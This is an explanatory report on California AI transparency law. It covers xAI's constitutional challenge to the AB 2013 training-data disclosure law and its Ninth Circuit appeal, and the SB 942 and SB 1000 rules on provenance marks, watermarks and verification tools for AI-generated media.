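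xAI offered two versions of the claim. Under the first, forced publication is a taking in itself, because a secret's value lies in keeping others out. Under the second, the law is a taking because it upsets the reasonable expectations on which the company invested. The law's reach back to 2022 helps this second version, since a company could not have planned for a disclosure duty that did not exist when it gathered its data.

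Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. The company described what AI developers do in general, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. It also acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

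xAI could repair this defect. Courts can receive confidential evidence under seal, so the company could describe a particular dataset to the judge without publishing it. A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic have complied without apparent harm. Sokhansanj argues that if the Attorney General treats their disclosures as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show that an equally general summary would cause it harm that the other two companies did not suffer.

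### The compelled-speech claim

xAI's second claim matters more for other laws. The company argued that AB 2013 forces it to speak on a particular subject, so the court should apply strict scrutiny, the test that AB 2839 had failed. It added that the law would fail an easier test as well, because consumers care how a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data.

The closest precedent in xAI's favor is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision. It concerned AB 587, a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. The trial judge had allowed the law as a requirement to disclose facts. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and applied strict scrutiny, because a company would have to express opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics"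 in categories that the state had chosen. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the court suggested a state could still require a company to disclose its existing rules.

Bernal thought AB 2013 was different. He began from the rule that a duty to publish information directly to the public normally triggers strict scrutiny unless the information is commercial speech. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about drug companies' reports to a state agency, the Ninth Circuit had defined commercial speech broadly enough to include information about an actual or potential transaction, even if it does not advertise anything. Bernal found that the disclosures AB 2013 requires probably fit this definition because they help people choose between AI models. For example, someone might want to know whether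 a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

xAI also argued that the state really wanted to influence Grok's answers by exposing biased data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from the California Labor Federation's arguments for the bill, and that nothing in the law regulates what a model may say. According to the long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he accepted that some people might use the disclosures to avoid models they thought politically biased. He considered that a choice consumers are entitled to make.

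Bernal still had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. The more lenient one comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Bernal was inclined to think AB 2013 met this standard, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertising. He therefore applied the other test, intermediate scrutiny.

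Under that test, xAI came close to winning a preliminary injunction. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he thought evidence might later show that high-level summaries have little value for important decisions, or that California demands more than it needs. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but a preliminary injunction requires showing that success is likely.

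California's two defenses are in some tension. The state can answer the trade-secret claim more easily if a summary can be as general as OpenAI's. But to answer the speech claim, it has to show that summaries help consumers, and a page that describes its sources as "publicly available data" does not help them much. xAI's claims that the same information is useless to customers and valuable to rivals are easier to reconcile, since a competitor's engineers could act on a list of sources that most customers would ignore. But xAI overlooks expert customers, such as a hospital deciding which model to buy.

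### Vagueness

A law violates due process if people cannot tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", gives a non-exhaustive list of topics without indicating what else to include, and refers to data used in "training" in one place and "development" in another.

Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He reasoned that a list of twelve topics gives a company more guidance than some laws the Ninth Circuit has upheld that have no list. He put off deciding how training differs from development until the parties could produce evidence of how the industry uses the terms. xAI had also asked whether a developer must describe systems it licenses from others, but it had not alleged that it licensed any.

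His reasoning is less convincing on how much detail the law requires. The law lists twelve topics a developer must address, but it does not specify whether "public internet data" is an adequate answer to a question about sources. Guidance from the Attorney General could resolve much of this uncertainty.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. In its opening brief of May 2026, the company called his ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argued that commercial speech means speech that only proposes a transaction, and that *Stolfi* does not apply because the drug companies reported to the government rather than the public. It also pointed out that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries and would rather not.

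California answered on July 15 that facts helping people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argues that the summaries help people judge where a model's biases or limitations might come from. This could help xAI revive its argument that the law is about bias, although telling customers about possible bias is very different from telling a company to remove it.

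Two groups filed briefs supporting the law a week later. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually litigates for free speech, argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote the free flow of accurate information about products. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute says xAI has not shown that the law unduly burdens its speech.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to the ingredient label on food. The group answers xAI's point about motive by noting that tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings. It also challenges Bernal's choice of test. In a 2019 case about cell-phone radiation notices, the Ninth Circuit expressly held that *Zauderer* applies even when a disclosure is not meant to prevent deception. This argument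 is strong in the Ninth Circuit because a later three-judge panel normally has to follow an earlier one. It might carry less weight in the Supreme Court, which has never clearly settled the question.

The nonprofit adds that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing about trade secrets. The comparison does not settle the dispute, because a food label lists ingredients without giving away the recipe, but a developer that listed every source and its size would reveal a good part of its recipe.

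xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. At the argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends, Popular AI reports. The state's theory does need a limit, since almost any fact about a company might interest some customer. The court had published no decision by November 28. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection, but its reasoning could bind later cases.

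Earlier that month, the Ninth Circuit had allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the court makes a similar distinction for AI, AB 2013 should fall closer to the requirements it allowed, because most of the twelve topics concern facts about the developer's own data.

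### What a ruling could do to other laws

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad win for xAI would endanger California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. If strict scrutiny applied whenever a state required an AI company to publish facts about its product, few such laws would survive. Supporters of AB 2013 think such a win is unlikely. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that joined the nonprofit's brief, called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low".

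A win for California might not protect those other laws either. Sokhansanj and Arnold think disclosure laws are more likely to survive a challenge when they require facts rather than judgments. They cite another California law, which required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked it because businesses had to give opinions about harmful content. Describing safety practices, as SB 53 requires, involves more judgment than listing data sources. A court could therefore uphold AB 2013 as a factual labeling requirement and still strike down parts of SB 53.

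xAI's concern about rivals is plausible, particularly for a dataset that a competitor could simply buy. But it is a reason to protect trade secrets, and legislators can do that without giving up disclosure. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the drug-price law in *Stolfi* kept them confidential too. AB 2013 has no such provision. A ruling for xAI on the takings claim alone would push California toward adding one, and it would pose much less danger to other transparency laws than a ruling on the First Amendment.

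## The AI Transparency Act and its rewriting

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, concerns the media that a generative AI system produces rather than the data that go into it, which are the subject of AB 2013. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, wanted people to be able to check whether an AI system had made an image, video or recording. The law relies on provenance data, which is information attached to a file that records its origin and any later changes. Nobody appears to have challenged the act in court, but legislators amended it before it took effect on August 2, 2026, and rewrote most of it eight weeks later.

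### What SB 942 required

Newsom signed the *AI Transparency Act* (California Business and Professions Code, 2024) on September 19, 2024. That version applied to any "covered provider", meaning the maker of a generative AI system that had more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California.

A covered provider had to put a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark that viewers do not see, in every image, video or audio recording its system created. The mark had to provide the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. It also had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible.

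The provider also had to offer users a manifest disclosure, a visible or audible label saying that content is AI-generated. Users could decline the label, so scammers presumably would have left it off.

Finally, the provider had to run a free public detection tool where anyone could upload a file or paste a link to learn whether that provider's own system had created or altered the content. OpenAI's tool, for example, would not have had to recognize an image from Google's system. Someone with a suspicious video might therefore have to try several tools, and negative results would not prove the video was real.

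None of these duties covered text. An early version of the bill required the detection tool to cover text, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final law did not. If someone used AI to write and illustrate a false news story, only the illustration would need a mark.

A provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee by contract to keep the marking function. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled the function, it had 96 hours to revoke the license. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel could seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. At $5,000 a day, a full year of noncompliance would cost about $1.8 million, which is very little for a large AI company.

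### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

*Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025), by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, moved the act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, to match Europe's timetable. Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. The European Union's AI Act has required similar machine-readable marks, on text as well as other media, since that date in August, although the European Commission (2026) says systems already on the market had until December 2.

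A mark does little good if social networks delete it or never show it to anyone, so AB 853 also gave duties to other businesses:

- From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in users' posts and make it available to viewers. These are social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million unique monthly users.
- From the same date, websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to place the required marks.
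- Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build a latent disclosure into devices first produced for sale in California from January 1, 2028. The devices must add it by default.

Becker's SB 1000 followed on September 30, 2026, and took effect immediately. The table compares SB 942 with the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), a news organization that tracks state legislation.

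| | SB 942 (2024) | SB 1000 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered provider | Maker of a publicly accessible system with over 1 million monthly users | Maker of any publicly accessible system |
| Visible label | Provider must offer one | No requirement |
| Hidden mark | Required in content the system creates | Also required in content it alters, except for minor edits such as cropping, resizing or color changes |
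| Details in the mark | Provider, system and version, time and date, identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
| Checking tool | The provider's own "AI detection tool" | A "disclosure verification tool", which a third party may run |
| Licensee removes marking | Provider revokes the license within 96 hours | Provider ends the license or sends a notice within 72 hours; after a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to comply or stop |
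| Exemptions | Video games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences not generated by users | Only video games not generated by users; assistive technology until 2029 |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | The same, but $50,000 for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology |

The tool's new name is more accurate because the tool reads marks and does not have to judge whether unmarked content looks artificial. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) warns companies that had just complied with the original act to revisit many of their measures.

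AB 2713, which Newsom signed the same day, rewrote the platform duties before they took effect. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must tell users whether provenance data identify a post as AI-generated or as captured by a device, name the system or device, and let users inspect the data. AB 853 had allowed platforms to meet the inspection duty by letting users download the content. Copyright owners feared this would lead to piracy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2713, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The new law instead lets platforms offer a download of the provenance data alone.

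AB 2713 also forbids platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content that users upload, view or download, to the extent technically feasible. The Governor of California summarized this as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", which is too broad because the prohibition applies only to large platforms, and they may ignore data that do not follow a widely adopted standard. The act does not stop users from removing a mark or companies from selling software that does so. Wicks had proposed banning such software in an earlier bill, AB 3211, which died in the Legislature in August 2024, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026).

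### One image under the current law

Suppose a company with 20,000 users offers an image generator in California in February 2027. SB 942 would not have covered a company that small, but SB 1000 does. If a user asks for a photograph of a flooded hospital, the company must embed a latent disclosure with all the required details in the file. If the user instead uploads a real photograph and asks the system to brighten it, the company does not have to mark the result.

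The user posts the picture on a large social network. If the mark follows a widely adopted standard, the network must detect it and tell viewers which AI system made the picture. A viewer can also upload the picture to the company's verification tool. A positive result shows where the picture came from, but not whether a hospital flooded. If the tool finds nothing, the picture may have lost its mark or come from another company's generator.

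The company has also licensed its generator to the maker of a design app and explained the law's duties when it granted the license, as SB 1000 requires. The app maker then removes the marking function, and the company finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1. It has 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday, to end the app maker's right to use the system or send a notice of the violation.

If the app maker receives a notice at that last moment, it has 96 hours, until 9 a.m. the following Monday, to restore the marks or stop using and offering the system. It must also report its choice to the company. If the app maker does not report, or reports that it did neither, the company must inform the Attorney General, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

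An unmarked generator could stay online for a week after the company discovered the problem, compared with four days under SB 942, but a licensee that made a mistake gets a chance to fix it. The larger weakness is that the 72 hours begin only when the company knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules. SB 1000 expressly says that providers need not monitor licensees, so a company that never checks may never face a deadline.

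If the company did nothing for ten days after its deadline, it would owe $50,000. It is less clear how much the app maker would owe. Anyone who violates the act owes $5,000 per violation, but the rule that counts each day as a separate violation does not mention licensees. A court might still treat the app maker as a covered provider, because it produced a modified system and offered it to the public.

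### How well marks survive

One way a provider can make content traceable is through metadata, which are details stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. The most prominent standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose Content Credentials attach a digitally signed record to a file. If someone alters the picture with software that does not update the record, the signature no longer matches, which reveals the tampering but does not prevent it.

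A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Software creates it by making changes to the pixels or sound that are too small for people to notice but that a detector can find. Fingerprint lookup leaves the file unchanged. The provider computes a short code from the content's appearance or sound and stores it in a database. A checking tool later computes the code of a suspicious copy and searches the database for a close match.

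Metadata can hold the most detail but is also the easiest to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original metadata, and ComplexDiscovery reports that messaging apps and social networks may strip metadata when they re-encode uploads. A watermark stays with the pixels but typically has room for little more than an identifier. That can be enough under California law, because the watermark may link to a page with the other details. A fingerprint cannot be stripped from a file, but looking it up requires the provider to keep a record of everything its system makes, and a heavily edited copy may not match.

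C2PA's standard therefore allows metadata to be combined with a watermark or fingerprint, which can help a tool find the original signed record if the file loses its metadata.

Metadata alone is plainly not "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Watermarks come closer to meeting that description. Older methods add the watermark to a finished image, while newer ones build it in as the model generates the image. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the newer approach as more secure and resilient.

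However, a watermark that survives ordinary handling may not survive someone who wants to remove it. TrustMark, one of the watermarks cited in the benchmark *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), was published together with a method of removal. In a second document titled *California AI Transparency Act*, on SB 1000, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls watermarking a technology "in its infancy". Its staff say that screenshots, compression and image editors can remove watermarks relatively easily. This is probably too harsh on the best watermarks, which are designed to survive such operations. But Becker also conceded that some marking methods cannot yet withstand file compression, added noise or deliberate attacks.

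SB 1000 keeps the strict wording but applies every requirement for the mark only "to the extent it is technically feasible". If a skilled attacker can remove a provider's watermark, the provider could argue that nobody knows how to make a better one. The law does not specify which attacks a mark must survive or require independent testing.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) finds the same gap in the European rules, which require neither a shared testing method nor an outside audit. The paper warns that marking could become a "compliance ritual". Regulators could build on the benchmarks researchers have already made for image, audio and video marks.

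False marks are also a problem. The Assembly committee's staff describe how someone could run a real photograph through an AI system and get it back essentially unchanged except for a watermark. A politician could do this to discredit a genuine but embarrassing picture. The exemption for minor edits may help, because a provider no longer has to mark a photograph that its system has barely changed. The requirement to state whether the system created or altered the content may also help, if providers use it to distinguish between the two.

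### Becker's case and the end of the visible label

Senator Josh Becker argues that the act helps people recognize scams, abusive deepfakes and election disinformation. He compared provenance data to a nutrition list at a press conference, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). In his press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), whose title gives the effective date a day early, he said the goal "isn't to tell people what to believe" but to give them better information.

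That claim is easier to defend than Becker's statement in KQED's *California Leads US With New AI Transparency Law* that anyone can put a file into a verifier and determine whether it is AI-generated. A verifier can only confirm that a file has a mark, and scammers have the strongest reason to use a generator that leaves none.

Dropping the visible label makes the law less useful to people who never think to check a file. Becker's main reason for dropping it was that labels mislead people by making labeled content look suspect and everything else look authentic. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) adds that visible labels are easy to fake.

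ForensicVB, a supporter of SB 1000, told the committee that offenders reportedly label real child sexual abuse material "AI-generated" so that investigators will focus on other files. This is a reason to distrust visible labels but a weak argument for this change, because offenders can add such a label whether or not the law requires AI companies to offer one.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. It pointed out that Washington State had just passed a similar law that keeps the label. CITED is right about accessibility, but SB 942's label was optional. A mandatory label would have helped viewers more, but it would also have invited the kind of First Amendment challenge that defeated AB 2839's labeling requirement for election satire.

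The hidden mark is also a compelled disclosure, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling in xAI's appeal over AB 2013 could affect it. The platform duties may be more vulnerable to challenge because they resemble AB 2655's labeling rule, which Judge Mendez found to conflict with Section 230. Platforms would have a weaker case this time because they only have to pass on information already associated with a file, not decide whether a post is deceptive.

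### Objections from industry, disabled people and open models

SB 1000 met little resistance. The Senate first passed it 33 to 1, and the Assembly committee had no opposition on file in June 2026. TechNet, a technology trade group, welcomed the end of the visible label but asked for an exemption for systems sold to businesses, more freedom to use data from the checking tools, and rules making licensees directly responsible for their own compliance. The final law requires licensees themselves to comply or stop, but it has no business exemption and still limits companies to the personal information that is "strictly necessary".

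Disability Rights California raised a different problem for people who speak through an AI-generated voice, such as some people with ALS or cerebral palsy. A mark on that voice could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. Legislators exempted assistive technology until January 1, 2029. After that date, the mark must state whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology. The statement corrects the misrepresentation, but it could make the disability more obvious to anyone who reads the mark.

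The new definition of a covered provider matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The Senate committee explains that legislators removed the user threshold partly to reach people who modify such systems. Becker defended the change by arguing that marking costs little compared with developing a model. That argument works well for a company that trains its own model, but badly for a student who adapts a free image model in a weekend and puts it on a public website. The student would face the same $5,000 daily penalty as Google, though they could reduce the work by using a third party's verification tool.

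The law will also be hard to enforce against open models. A person who downloads one can often delete the marking step, and the original developer may not know who did it. The 2027 rule for hosting websites could limit the supply of unmarked models, but it does not affect copies people already have, and foreign websites may ignore it.

### Compliance since August 2026

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38% of them. There appears to have been no comparable audit since the act took effect.

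Most large companies now appear to mark at least some of their output. ComplexDiscovery cites an August 2 report that OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Meta and Stability AI had adopted C2PA credentials or SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. The report found neither kind of mark in images from Midjourney, a popular generator, and two specialist publications had noticed the gap earlier in the year. Midjourney may still be complying, since it might use a mark that outsiders cannot detect. Adopting C2PA credentials is not enough to comply, because the law also requires particular details in the mark and a working public tool. Meta and Google did not answer when a reporter asked on August 3 whether they were complying, according to Piedmont Exedra.

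No enforcement action is known. SB 1000 also bars the state from continuing any case filed before September 30 over conduct that the new text allows, so a company that never offered a visible label no longer risks a penalty for that.
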